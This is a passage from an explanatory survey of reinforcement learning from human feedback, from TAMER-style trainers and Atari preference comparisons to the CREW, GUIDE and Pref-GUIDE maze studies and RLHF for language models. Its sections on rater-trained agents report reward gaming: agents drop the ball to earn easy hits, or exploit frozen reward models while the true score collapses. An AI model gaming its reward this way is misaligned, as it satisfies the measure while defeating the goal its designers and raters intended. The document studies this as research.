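Bowling requires little of that judgement. Every turn starts with new pins, and apart from the bonus for a strike or spare, one turn has no effect on later ones. A trainer who looks four seconds back and approves of throws that knock down many pins therefore rewards nearly the same thing as the score. Approving only of strikes could, in principle, lead to a perfect 270. People find it hard to position the figure and time the spin, but an agent can repeat both exactly once it has learned them. The agents surpassed their trainers through better execution, with little need for the foresight that Tetris requires.

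Trainers can also see the right answer in the balancing tasks and the letters, and they lack only the speed or steadiness to carry it out. A falling pole visibly leans to one side, and a crooked letter appears next to the correct one.

The ball-in-a-cup robot comes closest to a test of foresight when it starts without a demonstration. It is too weak to toss the ball high enough in one movement, so it must first swing it like a pendulum, and these early swings help only by setting up later movements. Celemin and colleagues point out that people cannot readily intuit how many swings a heavy ball and a slow arm need. Yet trainers who gave only corrections got the robot to catch the ball in about five more attempts than when it started with a demonstration, while policy search alone needed about 170 attempts in total. Celemin and colleagues assume that trainers' knowledge improves as they watch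 the effects of their corrections, so the trainers may also have learned during these attempts. If so, the robot did not exceed its trainers' foresight, but its attempts gave them a chance to improve their own.

Corrections of this kind depend on a trainer who can follow what is happening. Celemin and colleagues expect that in tasks with fast, complicated movements, such as flying a drone, trainers would often not know what to advise and would give few corrections. Their hybrid method would then learn about as slowly as policy search alone.

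## Atari games and simulated robots trained on human comparisons

The Bowling trainers had to watch the agent while it learned, so it could practise only as long as a person was willing to watch. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) let the agent practise without a person watching. People compared pairs of short video clips, a neural network learned to predict their choices, and the agent practised for as long as it needed with those predictions as its reward. Researchers later trained language models in much the same way.

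### From choices to a reward

The rater sees two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the one in which better things happen. The rater can also call a tie or say that the clips cannot be compared, in which case the pair is thrown away. The reward model assigns a number to every step of a clip, and R₁ and R₂ are the sums of these numbers over the two clips. Christiano and colleagues assume that the rater prefers clip 1 with probability

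e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

If both clips have the same total, the probability is 0.5. A lead of 1 makes it 0.73 and a lead of 3 makes it 0.95. In chess, a difference in Elo ratings corresponds to a probability of winning in the same way.

Fitting the model means choosing weights that give high probability to the choices people made. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the clip the rater chose. If the model gives clip 1 a probability of 0.73 and the rater picks clip 1, the penalty is 0.31. If the rater picks clip 2, it is 1.31. People sometimes pick the wrong clip even when the other is obviously better, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that one choice in ten is random. This stops the model from distorting its rewards to fit a single mistaken choice.

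Three processes run side by side:

1. The agent acts and learns, by ordinary reinforcement learning, to maximise the predicted reward.
2. The program picks pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour and sends them to a rater.
3. The reward model learns from all the comparisons it keeps in memory, and the agent uses the updated model.

### The rater judges and the agent plans

A TAMER agent depends on its trainer's foresight, but the agents trained by Christiano and colleagues plan ahead themselves, with discount factors of 0.99 for the games and 0.995 for the robots. The instructions for both sets of tasks asked raters to judge only what they could see in the clip, so the agent had to find out how to reach the outcomes they preferred.

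As in the earlier example of planning on human reward, a trainer who sees only two steps ahead can lead such an agent to choose action B over A, as long as the agent sometimes reaches B's payoff and the trainer is shown a clip of it to compare. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent values B at 0.73 times the predicted reward for its payoff, so it chooses B if that predicted reward is more than 1.37 times the reward for A.

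The weak point is again the size of the reward. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) point out in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* that comparing rewards of 10 and 11 produces the same label as comparing 10 and 100. The model can learn the difference only if it also sees comparisons with rewards in between. If it rated the reward of 100 at only 1.2 times the reward of 10, it would rank them correctly, but the agent could still choose wrongly when the larger reward is harder to get.

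Comparisons do rule out the overall generosity that trapped the far-sighted agents in the maze, because adding the same amount to the reward of every step raises both clips' totals equally. The zero point of the learned reward is therefore arbitrary, and Christiano and colleagues set the average to zero. They also hid the end of each episode from the agent, because an ending reveals information about the task. The arbitrary zero did no harm because the agent experienced every task as continuing, as in Knox and Stone's 2013 maze.

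### Simulated robots

The first tests used eight simulated machines, including a one-legged hopper, a four-legged "ant" and a robot arm. Most raters were contractors who didn't know the tasks or the method and had only a short description of the goal. They needed three to five seconds per comparison, so 700 comparisons took an hour or less.

With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true score on all eight tasks. Christiano and colleagues also used a program as the rater, which always chose the clip with the higher true score. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, depending on the task, except on the ant task, where people did clearly better. They were instructed to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, which turned out to be a useful intermediate goal. The true score also contained a bonus for staying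 upright, but it was less helpful.

With 1,400 comparisons from the program, the agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true score. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward also rewards behaviour that usually comes before a high score, which makes learning easier.

The human results come from one run per task, compared with five for every other condition, and on two tasks one of the researchers was the rater. The benchmark's original scores penalise large torques, the turning forces at the joints. Raters cannot see torques in a video, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty. This was reasonable for their purpose, but it means the human-only agents matched the part of the score visible in a clip.

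### Seven Atari games

For seven Atari games, raters gave 5,500 comparisons, which took about five hours. They first played each game for five minutes. The agent trained for 50 million steps and received human feedback on less than 1% of them. At 2017 prices, Christiano and colleagues estimated that a run cost about $25 in computing and about $36 in raters' time, valued at the US minimum wage.

Results were more mixed on the Atari games than on the robots. Agents trained on the program's comparisons matched or came close to agents trained on the game score in Beam Rider and Pong. In Seaquest and Q\*bert they came close but learned more slowly, and in Space Invaders and Breakout they never caught up. Agents trained on human comparisons usually did about as well as, or slightly worse than, those trained on the same number of the program's comparisons, and often about as well as those trained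 on 40% fewer.

The agent trained on human comparisons did worst in Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its blocks, and it never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of this game are confusing and hard to judge. If so, the length of the clips limited the raters' judgement as much as their own ability did.

In the racing game Enduro, agents trained on human feedback outperformed agents trained on the game's own score. The player earns points by passing other cars, and an agent that starts with random moves rarely passes one, so at first it learns almost nothing from the score or from comparisons made by a program that reads the score. People tended to prefer any clip in which the agent made progress towards passing a car, so it could learn from their feedback long before it scored.

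However, this advantage holds only for the learning algorithm that Christiano and colleagues used, a version of A3C. They note that the human-trained agent did about as well as DQN, an older algorithm that learns from the score. When Ibarz and colleagues later trained DQN on the program's comparisons, it scored 1,600 in Enduro, whereas A3C had scored 0 with a similar number of comparisons. A3C had failed largely because of its poor exploration, which human feedback helped it overcome.

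Christiano and colleagues did not report how well the contractors played, so the experiment cannot show whether any agent outplayed its raters.

### The backflip

The same method can teach behaviour that has no score. Christiano and colleagues used 900 comparisons, in less than an hour, to teach the simulated hopper to do a backflip, land upright and repeat. They used 800 comparisons to teach a two-legged robot to run on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach a car in Enduro to stay level with the traffic instead of passing it.

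It is hard to demonstrate a backflip with a one-legged robot, because the demonstrator would have to choose the torque at each joint many times a second. Judging which of two clips looks more like a backflip doesn't require that skill. OpenAI's blog post about the work, *Learning from human preferences*, describes how the researchers wrote their own reward function for comparison. It took them two hours, and the resulting flip was less elegant than the one trained with human feedback.

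The simulated robot's flip is the clearest case of an agent doing something its trainers could not do themselves. The researchers were the raters, and they also decided which flip was more elegant. Their judgement was the only measure of success, so this is not a case of an agent surpassing that judgement.

### Adding demonstrations

An agent that starts with random moves may never do anything worth comparing. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the player has to collect keys and avoid traps across many rooms, and points are rare. Ibarz and colleagues therefore added recordings of an expert game tester. The agent first learned to imitate the recordings, then practised using rewards from a model fitted to comparisons. They tested nine games with up to 6,800 comparisons each, or about nine hours of work at their estimate of 750 comparisons an hour.

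"Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari" reports that the agent beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games, although its results section names only one exception, Private Eye. The paper calls the agent's play strictly superhuman in two games, Pong and Enduro. Its table compares the agents with the human tester and with agents that had the same recordings but learned from the game score.

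| Game | Game tester, average | Agent with recordings and comparisons | Agent with recordings and game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
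| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

The "superhuman" label is weaker than it may seem, because the tester lost at Pong by eight points on average and never won a recorded game. The agent also beat the tester at Breakout, where the tester's best score was 79, but Ibarz and colleagues do not count this game, in which results varied widely between runs. In the other six games, the agent scored far below the person it had initially imitated.

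The comparisons in the table also did not come from people. To save time, Ibarz and colleagues used a program that reads the game score to label clips in most of their experiments, and some further comparisons ranked the tester's clips above the agent's. These agents never received the score directly, but each of the program's labels gave them a little information about it. Agents trained directly on the score did better in seven of the nine games, though they also had far more information, since the comparisons covered less than 1% of the comparison-trained agents' steps.

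Recordings of human play helped most in games that are hard to explore. Without them, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, no matter how many comparisons they received. In Enduro, the recordings hurt performance because the tester had played badly.

### When people rate the clips

Ibarz and colleagues also ran the experiment with contractors as raters. Agents trained on the contractors' comparisons did better than those trained on the program's only in Beam Rider. They did about as well in most games and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The contractors chose wrongly in 5 to 10% of pairs, but when the program was made to err at this rate, performance suffered seriously only in Montezuma's Revenge.

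The rest of the gap came from what people chose to reward. In Montezuma's Revenge the rater punished deaths, which did not lower the game's score, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout the rater cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes earn more reward by dropping the ball and making an easy hit after the restart. To encourage exploration, the rater also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, but this trapped the agent in repetitive behaviour that made no progress.

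The rater in Pong, like the raters in Enduro, rewarded a step towards the goal instead of the goal itself. This helped in Enduro, because an agent that keeps getting closer to other cars will soon pass them. But a Pong agent can keep hitting the ball without ever winning a point, just as the bicycle agent could keep earning its bonus for riding towards its destination without arriving.

### How agents exploit the reward model

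An agent that maximises predicted reward searches for behaviour that the model rates highly, some of which is good and some only overrated. Suppose a thousand behaviours are equally good, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The behaviour with the highest estimate is then overrated by about 3.2 on average. The harder the agent searches, the more of the model's mistakes it finds. A TAMER agent is less prone to this because it chooses among a few actions at a time, and its trainer can punish a bad one immediately.

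Ibarz and colleagues tested this by freezing reward models from successful runs and training new agents on them from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose model kept learning, although a finished model should make the task easier. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward kept rising while the game score collapsed. Human error was not the cause, because these models had learned from the program's comparisons.

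Such loopholes can come from timing. Ibarz and colleagues found that the learned rewards matched the true ones fairly well over 1,000 steps but less well over 25 steps. If the learned reward comes slightly too early, for example just before the player picks up an object, an agent may earn more reward by staying in that spot than by picking the object up.

Christiano and colleagues had seen a similar effect in 2017 when they collected all comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves.

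A frozen reward model sets a strict ceiling on performance, because further practice makes the agent worse. New comparisons can raise that ceiling. Once the agent uses a loophole often, the behaviour appears in the clips, the rater marks it down, and the model changes. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when the model was frozen, although the score sometimes dropped temporarily during normal training too, especially when labels were noisy. In the runs with contractors, new labels arrived about every six hours, or every 1.2 million steps, so the agent had a long time to exploit a mistake before anyone could correct it. Correction also depends on the rater recognising the loophole in a 1.7-second clip.

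### Recent studies with human raters

Programs that read the score are still the usual raters in this field. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) notes that most robotics research on human preferences uses them because people are expensive. According to a review cited in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026), researchers tested fewer than half of the algorithms published between 2012 and 2024 on people other than themselves.

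Where the two have been compared, the loss in score from using people's labels instead of a program's varies by task. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that agents trained on fixed sets of recorded robot movements averaged 78.6 over seven datasets with a program's labels and 75.5 with people's. The whole gap came from a simulated two-legged walker, where scores fell from 108.1 to 90.8 on one dataset and from 66.3 to 59.4 on another. The paper describes this drop as slight, but the 16% loss on the first dataset is substantial. Two other datasets have the same program-label results as each other, possibly because of a copying error.

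People may also disagree with the score for good reasons. In the experiment for *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of robots. When the higher-scoring movement looked clumsy or indirect, most of them preferred the other one, even though they could see the scores. The interface showed the scores to help with close calls, so some of the volunteers' other choices may simply have followed them.

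Kharyal and colleagues asked for ratings instead of comparisons. A comparison conveys at most one bit and cannot show that both clips are bad. Eight participants, most of them with a background in computing, each rated clips of a robot arm, the one-legged hopper or both, on a scale they chose themselves. They used between 4 and 12 levels. To fit the reward model, the program draws one clip from each level, ranks the clips by predicted total reward and penalises the squared difference between rank and rating. If three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the penalty is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.67.

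Participants often gave different ratings to clips with similar scores. Kharyal and colleagues see this as a sign that people have preferences the score misses. It could equally be that participants rated inconsistently, and having the same person rate the same clips twice would help tell the two apart. The instructions probably also contributed, since they told participants to prefer slow, controlled arm movements.

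For learning, it matters a great deal which explanation is right. Kharyal and colleagues show that with random errors the expected penalty for a clip is

(rank − average rating)² + variance of the ratings

The model's variance is fixed, so it fits the average rating. With enough ratings, random errors cancel out and the model ranks the clips correctly. If raters consistently prefer the worse of two clips, more ratings only reinforce the wrong order.

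The ratings in this study were good enough to be useful. After 100 ratings per participant, agents trained with the new method scored an average of 1,410 on the hopper, slightly less than agents trained on simulated ratings and well above the 724 achieved with an earlier rating method. Each reward model was frozen before the agent started to practise, an approach that had worked poorly in three of the Atari games. But the clips came from an agent that had learned from the true score, so they showed good hopping as well as falls. An agent that starts from nothing has to discover good hopping before anyone can rate it.

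## Fifty trainers, three tasks: the CREW, GUIDE and Pref-GUIDE studies

The hybrid agents in Mountain Car and Cart Pole used feedback from one or two trainers per task, and only nine people taught the first Deep TAMER agents. Boyuan Chen's group at Duke University has since compared human-only, environment-only and hybrid agents on the same three tasks, with 50 trainers. *CREW* tested a human-only agent, *GUIDE* added environment reward to the trainer's feedback, and *Pref-GUIDE* changed what the agent learns from that feedback after the trainer has left.

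### Tasks and trainers

| Task | What the agent does | Environment reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling | Sets where the ball starts, how far it rolls before it curves, and which way it curves | Number of pins knocked down |
| Find Treasure | Explores a maze to find a treasure in a random place | −1 per step, +10 for the treasure |
| 1v1 Hide-and-Seek | Chases a programmed opponent through a maze | −1 per step, +10 for the catch |

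Bowling is simpler here than on the Atari console. The agent chooses three numbers once per roll, and a game of ten rolls earns one point per pin, so the best possible score is 100. In the mazes, an episode lasts at most 15 seconds. The agent picks the next point to move to, and a planning program steers it there. The agent and the trainer both see the maze from above, but only the parts the agent has already uncovered. Until the target comes into view, the trainer can judge only how well the agent is searching.

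The 50 trainers were adults who knew neither the tasks nor the learning method. They watched instruction videos and received $20 each. In *CREW*, every trainer spent about 10 minutes on six short cognitive tests, then taught an agent for 5 minutes on Bowling and 10 minutes on each maze.

The agents made about two decisions a second, so ten minutes gave them roughly 1,200 steps of experience, whereas environment-only agents usually need millions. The environment-only agents did not train long enough to show where their performance would level off, so these studies compare how fast agents learn.

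### Trainer feedback alone

The original Deep TAMER agent predicted the human reward for each of four actions and took the best. This doesn't work when the action is a point in a maze, because there are infinitely many points. The version in *CREW*, continuous Deep TAMER, uses two networks. One predicts the human reward for a given state and action. The other proposes an action, and each update shifts its proposal in the direction that raises the predicted reward. The agent also adds a little random noise to each action, so it keeps trying alternatives that no trainer has asked for. It is still myopic, and it never receives the score. Trainers clicked one button for good behaviour and another for bad.

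The environment-only agents used DDPG and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a similar method that also encourages the agent to vary its actions. For the mazes, the researchers added an agent that received an expert-designed reward on top of the environment reward. This agent earned a bonus for uncovering new parts of the maze while the target was out of sight, and for getting closer to the target once it was visible. The expert-designed reward is dense, meaning it gives a signal at nearly every step, whereas a sparse reward arrives only at rare events.

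On Bowling, the human-only agents of the 15 trainers with the best test scores beat the environment-only agents by about 10 points on average. They also learned faster on Find Treasure but only matched the environment-only agents on Hide-and-Seek. The results for all 50 trainers followed the same pattern, with a smaller lead on Find Treasure. The agent with the expert-designed reward did best on Find Treasure.

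The order of the tasks is what one would expect for a myopic agent. In Bowling, the trainer's approval again nearly coincides with the score. In Find Treasure, the trainer has to value a step into unexplored territory, which helps later but is easy to recognise as sensible. In Hide-and-Seek, the target moves, so a step is good only if it cuts off the opponent. Both players have also changed position by the time the trainer has clicked.

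The human-only agents' lead on Bowling is less secure than their lead on Find Treasure. The researchers tested each saved agent on one game of Bowling, compared with 100 episodes in the mazes. The human-only agents also updated their networks about 1,360 times on average during the five minutes, compared with 600 times for DDPG and SAC, which may explain part of the difference. On Find Treasure they made slightly fewer updates than the others and still learned faster.

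### Adding environment reward

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, replaced the two buttons with a scale over which the trainer hovers the mouse. This gives the agent a score between −1 and +1 at every step, even while the trainer is undecided. The agent adds the score to the environment reward of that step:

r = human feedback + environment reward

It then uses DDPG to maximise the return with a discount factor of 0.99, so this hybrid optimises for future values of both signals. Because people react late, the program shifts each score back by 2 seconds in Bowling and 1 second in the mazes. The researchers chose these delays after trying the system themselves.

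While the trainer is working, another network learns to predict their scores from the agent's state and action. After ten minutes the trainer leaves, and this network supplies the scores for ten more minutes of practice. (The paper gives ten minutes of guidance for every task, but a later study of the same data gives five for Bowling.)

On Bowling, all the methods performed about equally well, with the hybrid slightly ahead of DDPG. The 10-point lead of the human-only agents in *CREW* did not stand out here. In the mazes the hybrid was clearly better:

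- With the top 15 trainers, its success rate was up to 30 "percent" higher than that of DDPG and up to 50 "percent" higher than that of continuous Deep TAMER.
- With all 50 trainers, it beat continuous Deep TAMER by up to 40 "points".

Zhang and colleagues don't explain whether "percent" means something different from "points". If DDPG succeeded in 40% of episodes, a gain of 30 percent would take the hybrid to 52%, and a gain of 30 points would take it to 70%. Points seem more likely, since the gap of 40 for all trainers then fits naturally with the gap of 50 for the best ones. Each figure is also the largest gap the researchers saw, and these may come from different tasks or moments, so subtracting 30 from 50 doesn't show how far the human-only agent was behind DDPG. The Pratt School of Engineering's news article *Training AI through Human Interactions Instead of Datasets* (2024) presents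 the 30% as a gain over earlier human-guided methods, but the paper gives it as a gain over DDPG.

The hybrid reached DDPG's level in at most half the time. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the maze the agents uncovered during an episode of Find Treasure. After two minutes of feedback, the top 15 trainers' hybrids explored faster than the DDPG agents. Later in training, both explored at a similar rate. The trainers therefore taught the agents to explore sooner, but the environment reward would have taught them this anyway.

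The reason the hybrid beat the human-only agent is less clear. The two agents differ in their learning signal, but the hybrid also received continuous scores instead of clicks, looked ahead instead of being myopic, and used a fixed delay instead of a window of possible delays. Any of these might account for part of the gap. Zhang and colleagues also did not test an agent that continued on environment reward alone after its trainer had left, so their results don't show how much the network that imitated the trainer contributed to performance in the last ten minutes.

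A hybrid agent from outside Duke also learned a task that an environment-only agent could not. The task was to move a can past obstacles with a simulated robot arm. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) collected human feedback from brain signals instead of a mouse. When people see a robot make a mistake, the electrical activity on their scalp shows a characteristic response. A network estimates the probability *p* of this response, and the agent receives 1 − *p* in addition to the environment reward.

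| Reward | Success rate in the last third of training |
|---|---|
| Sparse environment reward | 0% |
| Sparse environment reward and brain signals | 39% |
| Expert-designed dense reward | 54% |

The feedback for this arm came from replayed recordings of 12 people who had watched a real robot in an earlier experiment. Nobody was watching the arm itself, so a programmed rule presumably decided when to play the response to a mistake. Kim and colleagues showed that a noisy signal can get an agent started, but they did not test what the arm would have learned from people judging it themselves.

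### How the sum can change the best policy

Zhang and colleagues describe their method as a form of reward shaping. But only potential-based bonuses are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged in every task, and a trainer's scores do not have that form. The hybrid therefore optimizes a mixture of two goals, and the best policy for that mixture may not be the best policy for the task.

In the grid world, the robot could collect approval forever by never reaching the water. That danger is smaller in these mazes, because each ordinary step has a reward of -1 and the trainer can add at most +1. The total for such a step is never above 0, so an agent cannot get more reward by wandering than by finding the treasure.

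The trainer can still change which route to the treasure is best. Suppose the treasure is already visible, and the agent can reach it after four ordinary steps or take a detour of ten. The trainer likes thorough searching. They give −0.6 for each step of the direct route, because it ignores a dark corner, and +0.8 for each step of the detour. The final step earns +10 either way. Leaving out the discount, which changes little over so few steps, the totals are:

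| Route | Environment reward | Trainer's scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 − 4 = 6 | 4 × (−0.6) = −2.4 | 3.6 |
| Detour | 10 − 10 = 0 | 10 × 0.8 = 8 | 8 |

An agent trained on the environment reward would learn to go straight to the treasure, while the hybrid learns the detour. The detour would hardly lower the hybrid's success rate, because a few extra seconds still fit into a 15-second episode. Zhang and colleagues report success rates for the mazes, so their agents could have this distortion without it appearing in the results.

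Putting a weight λ on the trainer's scores limits the damage. The total reward is then 6 − 2.4λ for the direct route and 8λ for the detour, so the direct route wins as long as λ is below 0.58. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a sum of this kind, with a weight on the learned human reward. But a designer can't know the right weight without knowing how large the trainer's mistakes are, and a very small weight removes the help along with the harm. Shrinking the weight over time, as Knox and Stone did, avoids this choice. In *GUIDE* the weight stays at 1, and the network that replaces the trainer keeps adding the same bonuses.

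Robotics researchers have not settled the matter either. *OHP-RL* (2026), a paper on teaching robots to handle objects, calls reconciling human comparisons with the task reward a key challenge. It criticises earlier methods that pass human corrections through the agent's value estimates, because the environment reward can then weaken or distort the corrections. This is the reverse of the concern in the maze example, since here the environment reward may outweigh feedback from a trainer who is right.

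### Scores that change during a session

A network that imitates a trainer also copies the trainer's inconsistencies. Like Knox and Stone (2009), Ji and Chen suspected in *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) that trainers change their standard over time, praising any exploration at first and later expecting the agent to head for the goal.

Ji and Chen looked for evidence in the scores the 50 trainers gave in the GUIDE experiment. Each score belongs to a clip of three consecutive pictures. An image network turned every clip into a list of numbers, and a second program placed similar clips close together on a map. When Ji and Chen coloured the clips by score, high and low scores were mixed among similar clips for most trainers. This mixing was weakest in Bowling. For one trainer, they also picked eight clips per task and matched each with the most similar clip at least 100 time steps away. The paired clips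 looked almost identical but had received very different scores.

This is good evidence that trainers are inconsistent, but weaker evidence that their standards drift in one direction. Random scoring would produce the same mixed colours. So would a trainer whose reaction time differs from the fixed delay, because their scores would be matched to the wrong clips. Similar pictures can also deserve different scores. An agent that has just arrived in a corridor is exploring, while one that has circled there for ten seconds is stuck, and three pictures may not show the difference. Ji and Chen did not measure the size of the effect. A direct test would show trainers the same clip early and late in the session and compare the scores.

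### Comparing scores within five seconds

If trainers do change their standard, scores given close together should still be comparable. Ji and Chen therefore converted the scores into comparisons:

1. The program takes ten consecutive clips, which cover 5 seconds, and compares each one with every other. This makes 45 pairs.
2. In each pair, the clip with the higher score counts as the preferred one. If the scores differ by less than 5% of the scale, which is 0.1 on a scale from −1 to +1, the pair counts as a tie.
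3. The window moves forward by one clip and the program repeats the comparison.
4. A reward model learns from all the pairs with the formula that Christiano and colleagues used for human comparisons.

Suppose a trainer gives +0.6 for exploring early in the session, then later gives −0.1 for exploring and +0.4 for heading to the treasure. If 90% of the exploring clips come from the early part, their average score is 0.53. A network that predicts scores would then rate exploring above heading to the treasure, an order the trainer never preferred. Within any five-second window late in the session, heading to the treasure scores higher than exploring, so a model trained on comparisons within such windows learns the right order.

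At two scores a second, a ten-minute session yields about 1,200 scores, which the conversion turns into nearly 54,000 comparisons, although fewer than 11,000 of the pairs are distinct. The comparisons add no new judgements, since they all come from the same scores, and they lose the size of each difference.

The new agents continued from where each trainer had left off, and trained for another 15 minutes on Bowling and 50 minutes on each maze. They outperformed the GUIDE agents on all three tasks with feedback from the top 15 trainers, but did slightly worse on Find Treasure with feedback from all 50. Performance fell when Ji and Chen removed either the short window or the ties, which supports their view that trainers are more consistent over a few seconds than over a whole session.

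### Fifty reward models vote

Each of these reward models reflects a single trainer, including that trainer's lapses of attention. Ji and Chen therefore label each pair of clips with the average score from all 50 models. A model's score is 1 if it rates the first clip higher, 0.5 if it rates the two about equally, and 0 if it rates the second higher. If 30 models rate the first clip higher, 10 rate the two about equally and 10 rate the second higher, the label is (30 + 5) / 50 = 0.7. Ji and Chen then train a new reward model on these labels.

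The preference formula converts this level of agreement into a difference in reward between the two clips. A label of 0.7 gives the first clip 0.85 more reward than the second, and a label of 0.98 gives it 3.9 more. A small improvement that everybody notices therefore gets more reward than an important one on which people disagree.

Agents trained with the votes did best on all three tasks. On Find Treasure and Hide-and-Seek, they also beat DDPG with the expert-designed dense reward, which Zhang and colleagues had described as an upper bound for their method. Bowling had no such reward. The result shows that this expert reward was not the best possible one. It gave credit for uncovering the map and getting closer to the target, and a bonus for getting closer can mislead an agent when the shortest way leads around a wall. People who see the agent reach such a wall may well judge its next moves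 better than a distance formula does.

Ji and Chen compared the vote with two simpler ways of combining the trainers. Using only the majority's choice, regardless of the size of the majority, worked less well than the vote. Training one model on everybody's comparisons worked better than the vote in Bowling but worse in the mazes. They suggest that the pooled comparisons contradict one another where trainers have different habits.

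Voting helps most when people's mistakes are independent. If each of 50 models ranks a pair correctly with probability 0.6, the majority is right about 92% of the time, counting a tied vote as half right. Voting makes the result worse when the trainers share a mistake. If each model has a 60% chance of preferring the worse clip, for instance because its advantage is visible and its disadvantage comes later, the majority is wrong about 92% of the time. Fifty trainers who see only two steps ahead would all vote for action A over action B. The mazes hardly test this, since trainers can immediately see an uncovered corridor or a shorter distance to the target.

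### Test scores and the trainer as a limit

The cognitive tests in these studies come closer than earlier experiments to measuring the trainer's own contribution. Each test had six trials.

| Test | What the trainer did | Agents' results that rose with the score in *CREW* |
|---|---|---|
| Eye alignment | Lined up a ball with a distant target | None reported |
| Reflex | Clicked as soon as the screen changed colour | Hide-and-Seek |
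| Theory of behaviour | Watched a moving ball for 5 seconds, then predicted where it would be a second after it moved on | Find Treasure |
| Mental rotation | Picked the one piece of three that could not be turned to match another | Find Treasure, total |
| Mental fitting | Picked the one piece of three that fitted another | Find Treasure, total |
| Spatial mapping | Identified a maze from a video of an agent moving through it | Left out, because nearly everyone did equally well |

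These links are unlikely to be chance alone. *CREW* compares five tests and their combined score with three tasks and their total, which makes 24 comparisons. About one would be significant by accident. *CREW* reports eight, although they overlap and so are not independent. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern for their hybrid, with mental rotation and mental fitting as the strongest predictors. This way of grouping trainers is also fairer than the one in Mountain Car, where Knox and Stone ranked trainers by their agents' scores. Here the researchers ranked trainers by tests that did not involve the agents, so luck in training could not by itself put someone among the top 15.

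The tests measure different abilities a trainer might lack. A slow reaction does not make someone's judgement worse, but it attaches the judgement to the wrong moment, which matters most when the scene changes quickly. The theory-of-behaviour test is the closest to a measure of foresight in these experiments, but it has people predict the motion of a ball that moves by itself, one second ahead, while a trainer needs to predict the consequences of the agent's moves. High scores may also reflect general attentiveness, or practice with a mouse and computer games, all of which would also help with giving feedback.

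Combining the 50 models by vote nearly eliminated the difference between trainers. Agents that continued from the sessions of the top 15 trainers did about as well as the average over all 50. Ji and Chen suggest that voting filters out the noise from less consistent trainers and keeps the useful part of what they teach.

Their own vote count only partly fits this explanation. The 15 trainers with the lowest test scores made up 30% of the group. If their models had been much noisier than the others, they would often have been outvoted. With agreement rates of, say, 80% for the top 15, 70% for the middle 20 and 60% for the bottom 15, the bottom group would have cast about 26% of the winning votes. It actually cast 29.77% on Find Treasure, where the top 15 cast 29.85%, and 28.96% on Hide-and-Seek, where the top 15 cast 30.96%. The two groups' models therefore ranked clips much alike, even on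 the task where test scores had mattered most.

The gap may have closed for a simpler reason. The method has all 50 models vote, so agents from both groups would have practised on much the same reward and differed only in their starting points. The better trainers' advantage would then lie in something the ranking of clips does not capture, such as how promptly or strongly they responded while the agent was learning. Either way, other people's feedback could take an agent past the limit its own trainer had set, at least within the hour or less that these agents trained.

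None of the three studies reports how well the trainers played. *CREW* participants heard an introduction that mentioned "cognitive and gaming proficiency tests", but the paper gives results only for the cognitive ones. The studies therefore can't show whether agents outplay their trainers. The platform already lets a person control an agent directly, so the researchers could have made the comparison by having each trainer play some games of all three tasks.

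## Language models: raters' judgement against checkable reward

Human feedback is most widely used to train language models, programs that learn to write by predicting the next word in large amounts of text. AI companies usually refine these models with people's ratings of their answers, a step called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They also reward answers that a program can check, such as the result of a calculation. Researchers can therefore compare human ratings with environment reward on a far larger scale than in games and mazes. The strongest current argument that human judgement limits what an agent can learn is also mainly about language models.

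### The argument for a ceiling

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that rating an agent's advice before anyone has followed it, which they call prejudgement, "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance". People usually rate advice this way, so the reward measures what the rater expects to happen. If the agent finds a strategy that works but that the rater does not appreciate, it gets a low reward, and training makes it less likely to try that strategy again.

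Their remedy is grounded reward, a signal that comes from the consequences of an action. A health assistant could learn from a user's resting heart rate, and a language tutor from exam results. People can also supply grounded rewards. Someone who eats a cake and says whether they liked it is reporting a consequence, while an expert who predicts from the recipe that it will taste good is prejudging it. By this definition, the Bowling trainers gave grounded feedback because they waited for the pins to fall, while the Tetris trainers prejudged each placement they approved as soon as the piece landed. The results fit the argument, since the Bowling agents outscored their trainers and the Tetris agents stalled early, but the Tetris plateau had other likely causes.

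Later in the essay, Silver and Sutton drop the "usually" and write that agents trained this way cannot go beyond existing human knowledge. That does not follow from the first claim, because a rater may reward an idea that is new to everybody, just as a mathematician can often check a proof they could not have found. The argument applies only to ideas whose value the rater fails to recognise.

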